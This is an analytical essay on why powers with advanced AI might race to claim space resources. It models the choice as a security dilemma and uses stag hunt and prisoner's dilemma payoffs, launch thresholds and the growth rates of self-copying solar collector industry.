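# Pre-emptive claims on space resources as a security dilemma among powers with advanced AI

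## Why a power that would rather wait might expand first

A pre-emptive claim on space resources is one that a state or company makes mainly because it expects a rival to make the same claim soon. Suppose two parties each have AI that can do most human work, so either could soon build industry in space. Both would like to spend some years deciding what space should be used for before anyone claims it, but neither can see the other's plans. The first launches a series of unexplained cargo shipments, perhaps only for research. The second interprets them as the start of a claim and sends up its own machines early as a precaution. The first sees those machines and concludes that it was right to prepare. A few years later, both have self-expanding factories among the asteroids without having done the thinking they wanted to do first.

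A post-AGI power is a state, company or coalition with advanced AI (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). "Launch" here means any hard-to-reverse step that claims space resources, such as building self-expanding industry near the Sun or sending probes to other stars.

### What there is to claim

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a Forethought paper on what fast AI progress could bring, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give two figures for the scale of space resources. They write that Earth intercepts only around two-billionths of the Sun's output, though simple geometry gives about half a billionth. They also write that a civilisation that set out soon could possibly reach about 10 billion galaxies, each with around 100 billion stars.

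They worry that whoever takes offworld resources first could turn a temporary technological lead into a lasting material one, and come to dominate everyone else "without ever engaging in military actions". Their precedent is Russia, which grew from a modest tsardom in the mid-1500s to an empire some 50 times larger by 1900, partly because it had better weapons, and which still draws much of its power from that land. A cautious power that stayed on Earth could lose nothing it now has and still end up far weaker than a rival that expanded.

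### Why wait at all

The best-known case for waiting is in *The Precipice* (2020), a book by the philosopher Toby Ord. *What is existential security?*, an online commentary on the book, sets out Ord's three phases. Humanity first reduces existential risk, the risk of losing its whole long-term potential, to a low level and keeps it there. It then takes time to work out what it values, a phase Ord named the Long Reflection. It sets about achieving its potential, which could include settling the stars, only after that.

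Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, quotes several estimates of how long the long reflection would last: "centuries (or more)" from Ord, tens of thousands of years from Greaves and colleagues, and perhaps a million from MacAskill. Hanson calls the proposal "a spectacularly bad idea". Even if it has philosophical merit, a wait that long would require rival powers to trust one another for longer than any treaty has lasted.

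A newer version sets no timetable. *For A Deep Reflection* (2026), an essay by one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's colleagues, argues that AI could at some stage drive more progress in reflection in a few years than unaided humans could in a thousand. The case for reflecting before settling space is mostly historical. Had people settled the galaxy a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them; sixty years ago they would have taken segregation, and today they might take factory farming. Careful moral theories also disagree about what to build. Totalism, which values a population by its total welfare, could favour enormous numbers of barely happy minds. On a critical-level view, where lives below some threshold count against the total, the same outcome could be a disaster.

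One reader of the essay favored reflecting and expanding at the same time, arguing in a reply that a catastrophe during the wait would end everything and that long chains of reasoning go wrong unless people test them against the world. The encyclopedia-style entry *Long reflection* records the objection that applies most strongly to rival powers. It is that getting existential risk low enough to start reflecting will almost certainly require large irreversible decisions, including some about space, that the reflection was meant to settle. For example, a power that claims the asteroids to be safe from its rival makes one of these decisions before the reflection has begun.

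Asking a power to wait years is still far easier than asking it to wait centuries, but how much easier depends on how fast industry grows in the meantime. In the Forethought paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse write that fully automated industry might double its output every few years or even every few months. If output doubled every six months, the industry of a rival that started expanding while others deliberated would be 64 times its original size after three years.

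The necessary AI may not be far off. In the Forethought paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse saw a serious chance, as of March 2025, of AI far smarter than humans within the coming decade. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, Ord thought transformative AI was likely a decade away. Industry in space is a further step. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* questions the common assumption that Dyson swarms, vast fleets of solar collectors around the Sun, would follow within a few years of automated AI research.

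### The security dilemma

John Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, gave the name "security dilemma" to the idea that fear alone can set peaceful parties against each other. Herz began with groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Even if no group wants anything that belongs to another, each worries that the others may attack or dominate it, so each gathers power to escape the power of the rest. That makes the rest less secure, and they prepare for the worst in turn. Since nobody can ever feel entirely safe, "the vicious circle of security and power accumulation is on".

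The British historian Herbert Butterfield reached a similar idea in 1951, but with a different emphasis. According to Booth and Wheeler's *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (2008), Herz saw fear creating a structure of conflict between groups, while Butterfield traced the fear to a failure of imagination, in which people know that their own intentions are peaceful but cannot grasp how those intentions look to others. Butterfield called this inability to understand the other side's counter-fear the "irreducible dilemma" and saw no prospect of statesmen overcoming it. Herz disagreed, as Wheeler recounts in *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'*. The disagreement matters because leaders who can learn how their own cargo flights look to a rival can do something about the alarm. Otherwise, each will take the other's alarm as one more sign of bad intent.

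Booth and Wheeler also split the predicament into two parts. Leaders must first interpret what a rival is doing, then decide whether to respond with a show of strength or with reassurance. If they mistake a harmless rival for a threat and respond with strength, both sides can end up less safe, even though each wanted only safety. Booth and Wheeler call this result the security paradox, and it is what happened to the two powers among the asteroids.

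### Two games

Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked why the vicious circle Herz described is severe in some periods and almost absent in others. He started from two simple games.

The stag hunt comes from Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag and all eat well if every one of them stays at his post. If a rabbit runs past, any hunter can catch it alone, but then the stag escapes and those who stayed get nothing. Each hunter prefers a share of the stag to a rabbit, and a rabbit to nothing, so his only reason to leave his post is the suspicion that someone else will. Jervis notes that a hunter might suspect another of misunderstanding the situation, failing to control an impulse, or doubting a third member of the group. Voicing the suspicion makes matters worse, because it gives the others a reason to doubt the speaker.

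In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, and does best when the other cooperates. Both therefore defect, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Jervis notes that endless repetition changes this, since a player can then punish a defection in a later round. An irreversible launch leaves little room for later rounds in which to punish it.

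Two powers that would both rather deliberate are in a stag hunt, in which each one's first choice is for both to wait. Jervis gives three reasons why cooperation is harder for states than for hunters. First, a government content with the present may change its mind or lose office, and it cannot bind its successors. Second, states often reach for resources outside their borders to protect what they have. Third, many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe, which is the security dilemma. Britain, for example, needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy large enough to do that also threatened every other country with a coast or colonies.

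Planners can also overlook mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared three cases: Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, or both build and the advantages cancel out. It omitted the case in which neither builds. Among the three it considered, building was plainly the prudent course.

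### Attack, defence and telling them apart

Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables, which together define four possible worlds. The first is the offence–defence balance, or how much an attacker must spend to take something relative to what a defender must spend to keep it. Where defence is cheap, a state can make itself much safer while making its neighbours only slightly less safe, so it can wait during a scare. Where attack is cheap, waiting is dangerous. In the worst case, a state can become secure only by expanding, and even states that want nothing new "must then act like aggressors". The second variable is whether defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. Forts, for example, cannot be used to invade another country, so a state that relies on them gives its neighbours some evidence that it does not plan to attack.

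| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Cautious states arm as aggressors do, and striking first pays. | The dilemma remains, but cautious states may find policies that do not clash. |
| **Preparations look different** | No dilemma, but aggression can succeed. Cautious states can stand apart from aggressors and get warning of attack. | Doubly stable. Aggressors give themselves away and gain little. |

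A strong defence in space gives a nervous power a reason to hurry, because it protects whoever reaches empty territory first. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in the Forethought paper, think that star systems favour the defender, which should put a space race in the calmer right-hand column of the table. But that column is calm because every power already holds something that nobody can take, whereas the other stars and nearly all of the Sun's light belong to nobody.

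Jervis described parts of this problem on Earth. An invader that can put up good defences quickly may keep what it seized in the opening weeks, as Germany did in France in the First World War. When states seek buffer zones in regions without great powers, expansion tends to lead to more expansion, because each new holding needs protecting. Arthur Balfour complained about the territories Britain had to guard for the sake of India: "Those gateways are getting further and further away from India."

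The second variable, whether others can tell defensive moves from offensive ones, also does little to ease the dilemma. Jervis observes that a new transport link alarms the neighbours most when it has no commercial use, because then its purpose can only be military. Industry in space would have many commercial uses, and the same machines in the same orbit could be an asteroid mine or the first stage of an attempt to claim the Sun's energy.

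### Fear and greed

Some powers, here called expansionists, would launch even if they were certain that all the others would wait, because they want the resources, the glory, or a universe run on their own values. A security seeker would wait if it had that certainty. The subject here is the security seeker, and expansionists matter as one of the things it fears. Two security seekers face a stag hunt, while two expansionists face a prisoner's dilemma if they would still prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race.

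Outsiders can rarely tell whether a state is acting from fear or ambition. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, points out that the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or from fear of loss, and that if behaviour revealed the motive, states would notice that they were in a security dilemma and try to get out of it. Even historians with open archives struggle to separate the two motives. The Cuban missile crisis looks at first like two frightened powers trying to keep each other in check. Later research suggests that Nikita Khrushchev also had an offensive motive, since he wanted the missiles partly to put pressure on West Berlin. But Berlin mattered so much largely for defensive reasons, which were to prop up East Germany and keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands.

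The harder case is what Jervis calls a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would give up expansion in exchange for safety, but no available arrangement can make them safe. This may be because technology is moving too fast or because each fears that the other's relative power is growing. Conciliating a state in that position is as fruitless as appeasing an aggressor, even though its motives are defensive. Post-AGI powers could plausibly face such a dilemma if a few months' lead in space were enough to decide the outcome. Evidence of a rival's restraint can remove a fear that rests on a mistake, but if the fear rests on the speed of the technology, that evidence would be out of date almost as soon as it arrived.

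### Who has described the race

People who think about advanced AI often worry about a race for space resources, but they usually describe it as a grab. In the Forethought paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse warn of "an all-out race to grab resources" and call for international agreements well in advance. They don't use the term "security dilemma" when discussing space. They apply it to missile defence, where a nuclear power that expects its rivals to gain an effective shield might strike before it loses its advantage. They come closest to describing expansion driven by fear in a passage on competitive pressure, where newly valuable resources reward whoever is most willing to seize them and more scrupulous powers lower their standards to keep up.

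Jordan Stone's *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes successive contests for Earth, the Solar System and the galaxy. Stone guesses that the first will settle about 70 percent of the long-term future and the second nearly all the rest. The danger in this account is a single actor who sets out to take control, perhaps using an asteroid-mining business as a front. Stone presents the other powers mainly as noticing too late.

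A commenter on Stone's post objected that no such lead would open up, because every faction able to build self-replicating industry would start immediately for fear of falling behind. This is security-dilemma reasoning, though the commenter didn't call it that. The commenter also didn't address whether any faction would prefer to wait, or how confident it would need to be that the others would wait too.

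## The choice between waiting and launching as a game

How sure a power must be of its rival's restraint for waiting to be the better choice depends on how much it values four outcomes. Suppose two equally strong powers each choose once whether to wait or launch, without seeing the other's choice. Let W be a power's payoff if both wait, T if it launches while the other waits, P if both launch, and S if it waits while the other launches. The numbers below are only illustrative and show one power's payoffs. The other's are the same with the roles reversed.

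| | Rival waits | Rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| **Power waits** | W = 10 | S = 1 |
| **Power launches** | T = 8 | P = 4 |

A payoff covers everything a power cares about, including resources, safety and the chance to deliberate. In the example, each power most prefers that both wait. Its second choice is to launch alone, which wins the resources but commits it before it has finished deliberating. A mutual race is much worse, and waiting while the rival takes nearly everything is worst. Jervis gives the same order of preferences for the stag hunt.

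### The launch threshold

Two gaps between these payoffs decide what a cautious power should do:

- g = W − T = 10 − 8 = 2. This is what a power gives up by launching against a rival that waits.
- L = P − S = 4 − 1 = 3. This is what a power loses by waiting when its rival launches, compared with having launched as well.

Let p be the probability that the rival launches. A power that waits can expect (1 − p)W + pS, and a power that launches can expect (1 − p)T + pP. Waiting is better when

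(1 − p)(W − T) > p(P − S), or (1 − p)g > pL.

Solving for p gives the launch threshold, the probability of a rival's launch above which a power does better to launch too:

p* = g / (g + L) = 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.40.

If a power puts the chance that its rival will launch at 30 percent, waiting is worth 7.3 and launching 6.8. At 40 percent, both are worth 6.4. At 45 percent, waiting is worth 5.95 and launching 6.2, so a power that wants to wait, and thinks its rival will probably wait too, should still launch.

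*Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025) derives the same cutoff for conflicts in general. It sets the payoff at 1 for mutual peace and 0 for mutual conflict, which changes the symbols but not the threshold, because only the ratio of g to L matters. The threshold also has to hold for both sides. If one power has good reason to fear the other, it will launch, and the other has to plan for that even if it had no fears of its own.

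Changing one payoff at a time shows how sensitive the threshold is.

| Change to the example | g | L | p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 0.40 |
| Launching alone is worth 9.5 instead of 8 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.14 |
| Waiting while the rival launches is worth 3 instead of 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Waiting together is worth 14 instead of 10 | 6 | 3 | 0.67 |
| A mutual race is worth 2 instead of 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |

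The last row shows that a worse race makes a nervous power more willing to wait, because joining the race would leave it little better off than staying out. This holds only if the power that waited doesn't suffer as well. Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, find the same problem with weapons. More weapons make an attack less rewarding, but they can also make a surprise attack much more damaging to its victim, which gives each side more reason to strike early. In their model, extremely destructive weapons such as nuclear warheads keep the peace, while moderately destructive ones such as guns can undermine it. A power that armed its asteroid bases to discourage a race could raise L for every power that had not yet built bases.

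### Two stable outcomes

The game has two stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, in which neither power can do better by changing its own choice alone. A power that switched to launching when both were waiting would lower its payoff from 10 to 8, and one that switched to waiting when both were launching would lower it from 4 to 1. Both powers prefer the outcome in which both wait, but each should launch if it expects the other to.

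In 1988 the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed risk dominance as a way to compare how risky such outcomes are. In a two-player game, each player's loss from departing from an outcome alone is multiplied by the other's, and the outcome with the larger product is risk-dominant (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993, *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*). Here the product is g × g = 4 for mutual waiting and L × L = 9 for a mutual launch, so launching is risk-dominant even though both powers prefer mutual waiting.

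When the powers are equal, the test is whether g exceeds L, or equivalently whether p* exceeds one half. A power that knew nothing about its rival and gave it a 50 percent chance of launching would expect a payoff of 5.5 from waiting and 6 from launching.

Harsanyi and Selten's full theory favors an equilibrium that is better for everybody before it considers risk dominance, so under it the two powers would wait. One argument for that ranking is that players who know they would talk each other into the better outcome can reach it without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson doubt this, and give the example of a bet that wins you $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and loses you $90,000 if the stranger declines. They expect many people to hesitate even after talking to the stranger, and for good reason, since accepting loses money on average if the chance that the stranger declines is above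 10 percent.

A promise to wait is weak evidence in the launch game too, because a power would make it whether or not it planned to launch. A power that has decided to launch still wants its rival to wait, because it then gets 8 instead of 4. Players in laboratory experiments also often fail to reach the better outcome.

### When the game changes

The stag hunt depends on both g and L being positive. If either changes sign, the powers are playing a different game.

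| | L is positive (P > S) | L is negative (S > P) |
|---|---|---|
| **g is positive (W > T)** | Stag hunt. A power waits if it trusts its rival enough. | No dilemma. Waiting is best whatever the rival does. |
| **g is negative (T > W)** | Prisoner's dilemma, provided that W > P. Launching is best whatever the rival does. | Chicken. A power launches if it expects its rival to hold back. |

If launching alone were worth 12 in the example instead of 8, each power would do best to launch even if it were certain its rival would wait. Both would launch and get 4, although each would have got 10 if both had waited. In a single round of this game, proof that a rival intends to wait would not change a power's choice. Only different payoffs would help, such as a penalty for launching or a larger reward for restraint.

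A security seeker facing an expansionist knows that its rival will launch. Despite its preference for waiting, it does better by launching too, which gives it a payoff of 4 rather than the 1 it would get by waiting.

The fear fades as L shrinks. If waiting while the rival launched were worth 3.9, L would be 0.1 and the threshold about 95 percent. Jervis argues that a state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other does and then respond. By contrast, a hunter who will starve if he misses today's meal is likely to chase the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions.

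### Which game a real power would be in

People who study the race to build superintelligent AI disagree about whether launching first beats joint restraint. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the dangers of such a race make it a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, because each side cares about its capability relative to its rival's. It models this by subtracting some fraction of the rival's capability from each side's own.

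The case for a stag hunt is weaker for space resources than for superintelligent AI, which could escape the control of the state that built it, whereas a fleet of solar collectors needn't endanger its owner. The case for a prisoner's dilemma carries over easily. If each power in the example subtracts a quarter of its rival's payoff from its own, waiting together is worth 7.5 and launching alone 7.75, so the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If each subtracts only a tenth, the game remains a stag hunt, but the threshold falls from 0.40 to 0.24. Ordinary rivalry could therefore make it much harder for the powers to trust each other enough to wait.

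Powers that soon have all the resources they can use should be less tempted to launch first. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a case in which the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one power dominate all the others. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each country values every tenfold increase in its resources equally, that gamble is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100 units. Agreeing to split the resources evenly would give each country 5,000.

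If those figures describe a launch and each factor of ten is worth one point, taking everything is worth 4 points, half of everything 3.7, the gamble of a mutual race 2, and ending up with a single unit 0. T is still larger than W, so even powers with little use for extra resources are in a prisoner's dilemma if resources are all they care about.

The value of deliberating together has to close the gap, and it does if a power thinks deliberation is worth more than doubling its resources. But L is 2 points, so even if deliberation were worth a tenfold increase, the threshold would be only about 0.26. Waiting would become risk-dominant only if deliberation were worth more than a 200-fold increase, and few governments have ever valued it that highly.

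A power might also hope to claim the Sun's energy first and deliberate afterwards. If it can, it loses little by launching alone, and g shrinks towards zero. A power could find it easier to justify launching collectors near the Sun that it could later share or take down than probes that nobody can recall. But its rival would have no guarantee that it would ever reconsider.

How much a power loses by being late depends on how vulnerable it is. Jervis compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, an island with stable politics, could wait for an aggressor to show its intentions before acting. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and would have been in grave danger by then, so it claimed a right to interfere early in other countries' affairs. American officials later disagreed about their own country's vulnerability when debating a crash programme to build the hydrogen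 bomb. Opponents thought the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought that if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The two camps could have agreed about Soviet intentions and still disagreed about the programme, because they assumed different values of L.

In *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, Jordan Stone suggests that whoever started a Dyson swarm first could end up with enough energy to destroy a swarm started later by a rival. That would make L enormous. A commenter doubted that the Solar System would matter so much, because fast growth on Earth might already have made one power dominant, leaving it no rival to fear in space.

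### Many powers

With more than two powers, trust has to stretch further. Suppose there are n powers, and one launch spoils waiting for all the others. A power that waits gets W only if all n − 1 of its rivals wait, and S otherwise. If each rival launches with probability q, independently of the rest, the chance that they all wait is (1 − q) multiplied by itself n − 1 times. Waiting makes sense only if

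(1 − q)^(n − 1) ≥ 1 − p*.

With ten powers and a threshold of 0.40, (1 − q)⁹ must be at least 0.60, so q can be at most about 5.5 percent.

| Number of powers | Highest chance of launching that a power can tolerate in each rival |
|---|---|
| 2 | 40% |
| 3 | 22.5% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 10 | 5.5% |
| 20 | 2.7% |

If nine rivals are each 94 percent likely to wait, there is a 43 percent chance that at least one will launch. That is already too high, even though such a group would seem trustworthy.

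Van Damme and Carlsson use the same condition for a party of hunters who might each run into a hare, independently of the others. If instead a single false alarm would set off every rival at once, the chance of at least one launch would be no higher than the chance that any particular rival launches. A power could then tolerate a 40 percent chance of a launch by each rival, however many rivals it had. Real powers would probably fall between these two cases, since they would watch the same events but have different governments.

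The assumption that a single launch ruins the case for waiting is also strict. If the remaining powers could contain one launch, so that only a second would spoil waiting, then waiting could remain the better choice even if each of the nine rivals had a nearly 15 percent chance of launching. A coalition able to deal with one defector would therefore raise the acceptable chance of launching per rival almost threefold.

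Other assumptions make the problem much worse. Van Damme and Carlsson also study hunters who estimate the number of hares from slightly different evidence. A hunter on the borderline between staying and leaving should then treat every possible number of others who stay as equally likely. With ten hunters, the chance that all the others stay is only one in ten. Under this reasoning, waiting is the better choice only if g is greater than (n − 1)L. For ten powers and the example's L of 3, g would have to exceed 27, but it is only 2. Harsanyi and Selten's measure of risk is slightly more lenient for ten players, requiring a threshold above roughly 0.82 instead of 0.90. The example fails both tests by a wide margin.

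### If the powers choose more than once

*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) argues that the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma are usually inadequate models of conflict between states. It recommends studying how states can enforce agreements without a higher authority. A model with a single simultaneous choice leaves out a great deal, including a power's option to wait this year and decide again next year.

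In the model that Chassang and Padro i Miquel use, two groups decide in every period whether to attack, and peace brings a benefit for as long as it lasts. If the benefit is 1 a year and a power values each year at 90 percent of the year before, lasting peace is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, the same as W in the example. If the power values each year at less than 87.5 percent of the year before and the other payoffs stay the same, W drops below 8 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 87.5 and about 91 percent, the game is a stag hunt in which launching is risk-dominant. Above that, waiting is risk-dominant. A modest difference in patience, such as that between a secure government and one facing an election, could move a power from one game to another.

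Much of the value of deliberating about space, though, would come at the end, when the powers settled what to do, rather than as a steady yearly benefit. If they hadn't agreed by then on who gets what, each would have a reason to launch shortly before the deliberation finished, and the others would expect this.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models an AI race in which each player chooses when to deploy a technology that could ruin everyone but would bring a large prize to the winner alone. The model contains a "suicide region", where competition makes players deploy as fast as they can even though they expect a net loss. They deploy too early even if each fully counts its own share of the ruin, because the total damage in a two-player race is twice that share. The paper extends this result to any race with a shared risk of catastrophe and little reward for coming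 second. A race for space would qualify if latecomers really did get almost nothing.

Taking turns can help. Acemoglu and Wolitzky consider a version of the game in which one side moves first and the other responds to what it sees. With the example's numbers, a power that launches first provokes a launch in reply and gets 4. If it waits, it gets 10 against a security seeker and 1 against an expansionist. It should therefore wait unless the chance of facing an expansionist is above two-thirds, compared with 40 percent when both choose at once. The improvement disappears if the rival mistakes waiting for launching too often, which in the example means more than 44 percent of the time.

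This is encouraging, but it assumes that a first mover that chooses to wait can't launch later. Other powers can see a launch, and the power that launched can't take it back. Waiting has to continue every day, and a power that waited yesterday may launch tomorrow.

### Unequal powers

The danger may be greatest between equal powers. Chassang and Padro i Miquel find that when each side is slightly unsure how the other values peace, peace lasts only if the product of the two sides' g is larger than the product of their L. For the two equal powers in the example, these products are 4 and 9, so peace fails. If one power is far stronger, it loses little by moving late, since it would win anyway, and its weak rival gains little by moving early. Suppose L therefore falls to 0.5 for both, while the strong power's g falls from 2 to 1 because it is more tempted to grab everything. The products are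 then 2 and 0.25, which makes waiting much the safer choice. The weaker side must still be strong enough to make an unprovoked attack unattractive, or the strong power's g would turn negative.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) distinguishes a frontrunner, which may be able to pause from a position of strength, from a laggard, which is tempted to cut corners to catch up. Space could give the laggard an unusually good opportunity to do so. Stone, replying to a comment on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, argues that a country far behind on Earth could overtake the leader by starting a Dyson swarm early or investing heavily in one. If so, the laggard has a strong incentive to launch, and the leader could lose its advantage by launching late. A large lead therefore reduces the pressure on both sides only if an early launch can't reverse it.

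### Launching by degrees

Each power could launch in stages, building one mine, then a refinery, then a small array of collectors. Jervis points out that dividing one large exchange into many small ones helps cooperation, since each side can see whether the other has kept its word before it risks more. Any one betrayal does little harm to the victim and gains the betrayer little compared with continued cooperation.

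Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) applies this idea to industrial growth. The United States could pledge to cap how much new power generation it builds each year, and China could respond in kind. The essay calls such arrangements iterated prisoner's dilemmas, but also says that almost nobody wants extremely fast growth. If the leaders don't want it either, the situation is closer to a stag hunt, and the pledges should be easier to keep.

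According to the other Forethought essay, on early agreements, gradual cooperation of this kind requires that each side can observe the other's resources and capabilities well enough, that both care enough about the future, and that no single betrayal can be decisive. The last condition is the hardest to meet in space, where factories could build more factories. A rival that matched each small step would fall behind if it was late even once.

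## How a head start in the Solar System could become permanent

How far behind a late power falls depends on how fast industry in space can copy itself. If an industry uses its output to build more of itself, starting a year before a competitor gives it an extra year of growth, rather than the extra year of sales a factory on Earth would get. It can keep that lead until the material or the sunlight runs out.

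### Collectors that make more collectors

Solar collectors power mines and factories, which turn rock into new collectors, which power more mines and factories. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked through the best-known version of this loop, which takes the planet Mercury apart. They wanted to show how easily a civilisation could gather enough energy to send probes to other galaxies.

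Their plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. They assume that a third of the collected sunlight becomes usable power, that a tenth of that power is used to launch material off the planet, and that half of the material can be made into collectors. Making the collectors and moving them into orbit takes five years, so the power supply stays flat at first. It then jumps as each batch comes online, and after a few rounds the jumps merge into smooth exponential growth. Mercury is completely dismantled after 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass is removed in the last four years.

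Jordan Stone, who described the three successive contests for Earth, the Solar System and the galaxy, has called the five-year wait essentially the industry's doubling time. The plan's assumptions imply much faster growth. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a square kilometre of collectors in constant light could supply the energy to lift about a million tonnes of material a year, enough for roughly 130 square kilometres of new collectors. Even with a five-year wait for every batch, the total collector area would eventually double about every eight months.

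In *The far future of intelligent life*, a talk about the same work, Armstrong called the schedule unrealistically long because people who set out to do this would finish in 15 years or less. Waste heat is a reason to doubt that they could work so fast. Lifting all of Mercury takes about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. If most of that work happened in four years, and heat equal to one percent of it stayed at the surface, the surface would reach about 2,400 kelvin, well above the melting point of iron.

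But nobody would need the whole planet. The plan provides enough metal for reflectors half a millimetre thick, while Armstrong and Sandberg think the most likely design is a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a light frame. Stone prefers to mine asteroids, which have far more surface per tonne to shed heat from. Heat therefore limits the final burst much more than the early growth, which decides who gets ahead.

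Nobody has yet built a factory in space that can copy itself. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* lists what companies were planning or flying by early 2026. Google had announced solar-powered satellites carrying AI chips, SpaceX had asked American regulators for permission to operate up to a million data-centre satellites, and a Chinese constellation with 12 working satellites had run an AI model in orbit. All of this hardware comes from factories on Earth. One reader of Stone's post thought today's research was as far from a self-copying factory in deep space as a medieval blacksmith was from a modern battery plant. Advanced AI could narrow that gap a great deal, but a power would still have to build and test the first factory.

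### What it costs to start late

Stone rebuilt the Mercury model with asteroids, different orbits and the cost of refining. Stone estimates that once the loop is running, a first mover's collectors cover about 80 times their original area after four years. A rival that starts then has to invest 80 times as much to match them. If the first mover spent $500 million, the rival would need $40 billion, and making and launching that many collectors might take so long that the rival never caught up.

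Growing 80-fold in four years means doubling about every 0.63 years, or seven and a half months, which is close to the rate in the Mercury plan. It also fits Stone's statement that 99 percent of the material comes out in the last four years, since everything mined before then would be about 1/80 of the total. But the 0.63 years is only a rough guide, because Stone puts the growth after five years at 150-fold, and steady doubling at this rate would give about 240-fold.

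Growth could also be much faster. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, gave the example of an industry that starts at a million tonnes and doubles every month, which could process a mass equal to Mercury's in about four years. Stone agreed that turning asteroid rock into collectors might take only days or weeks, but suspected that a shortage of something rare, such as material for onboard computers, would limit growth.

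If two powers start with equal investments and grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same, so exponential growth alone does not widen a lead. The lead becomes permanent when nothing is left to claim. The table shows how the two powers would then have divided the Solar System if each kept whatever it reached first.

| How late the second power starts | Its final share if industry doubles every 0.63 years | Its final share if industry doubles every month |
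|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 48% | 33% |
| 6 months | 37% | 1.5% |
| 1 year | 25% | 0.02% |
| 2 years | 10% | Almost nothing |
| 4 years | 1.2% | Nothing, because the leader has finished |

These shares show how much a power loses by waiting while its rival launches, which is the quantity L in the launch game. At the slower rate, a power that could spot a launch and respond within a month would end up with 48 percent instead of 50, so it could reasonably wait even if it trusted its rival very little. At the faster rate, the same one-month delay would reduce its share by a third, and a six-month delay would leave it with almost nothing. Two governments with the same opinion of each other could still disagree about whether waiting is safe because their engineers expect different doubling times.

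The table assumes that nobody takes anything from anybody else, so it leaves out Stone's worry that the leader would destroy its rival's swarm. In Stone's model, a first mover with a small head start has about five times as much energy as its rival near the end of construction. At a doubling time of 0.63 years, a fivefold advantage corresponds to a lead of about a year and a half.

Stone also expects powers to build in front of each other, closer to the Sun, and gives this as a reason to expect a single winner. At half the distance from the Sun, a quarter of the collector area catches the same sunlight, though each collector has to survive four times the intensity. The winner needn't be the power that started first, because a latecomer with collectors that tolerate more heat could build closer in and shade the leader's swarm.

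At one-third efficiency, 0.1 percent of a swarm would produce about 1.3 × 10²³ watts, which is some 700,000 times the sunlight reaching Earth and seven billion times the energy that people use today. Stone writes that it would generate 700 million times more energy than Earth, but that number is about right for a complete swarm compared with the sunlight reaching Earth. The corrected output is still overwhelming, and going from 0.1 percent to a complete swarm takes only ten more doublings, or a little over six years.

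Stone's dates are much less certain than the arithmetic of growth. Stone thinks construction could start between 2035 and 2060 and would take 20 to 60 years. When Kokotajlo asked where the second range came from, Stone called it the subjective opinion of someone who had spent a decent amount of time on the subject.

### Could the contest end on Earth first?

Stone's rough 70/30 split between the contests for Earth and the Sun may give the Sun too much weight. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, commented that growth on Earth might already have made one power dominant.

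Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by Davidson, sets out the reasoning. Countries today grow roughly exponentially, so a country with eight times another's output keeps eight times its output as long as both grow at the same rate. Once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can spend its output on more labour, which produces more output. The growth rate may then rise with the size of the economy. Davidson models this as

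Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. Suppose two economies of 60 and 40 units neither trade with nor copy each other, and start out growing at 6 and 4 percent a year. The larger one has 69 percent of their combined output after ten years, 86 percent after fifteen and 93 percent after sixteen. The formula reaches infinity a few months later, so it can describe only part of any real economy's growth.

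Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow as a bloc. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so if other countries traded among themselves, they would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share by leading in AI, much as Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. Together with its allies, it already has more than half. Cutting off trade would hurt everyone, since no country can make advanced chips alone. But Davidson argues that a leader might accept a short slump, or threaten one to win a trade deal that lets it keep pulling ahead.

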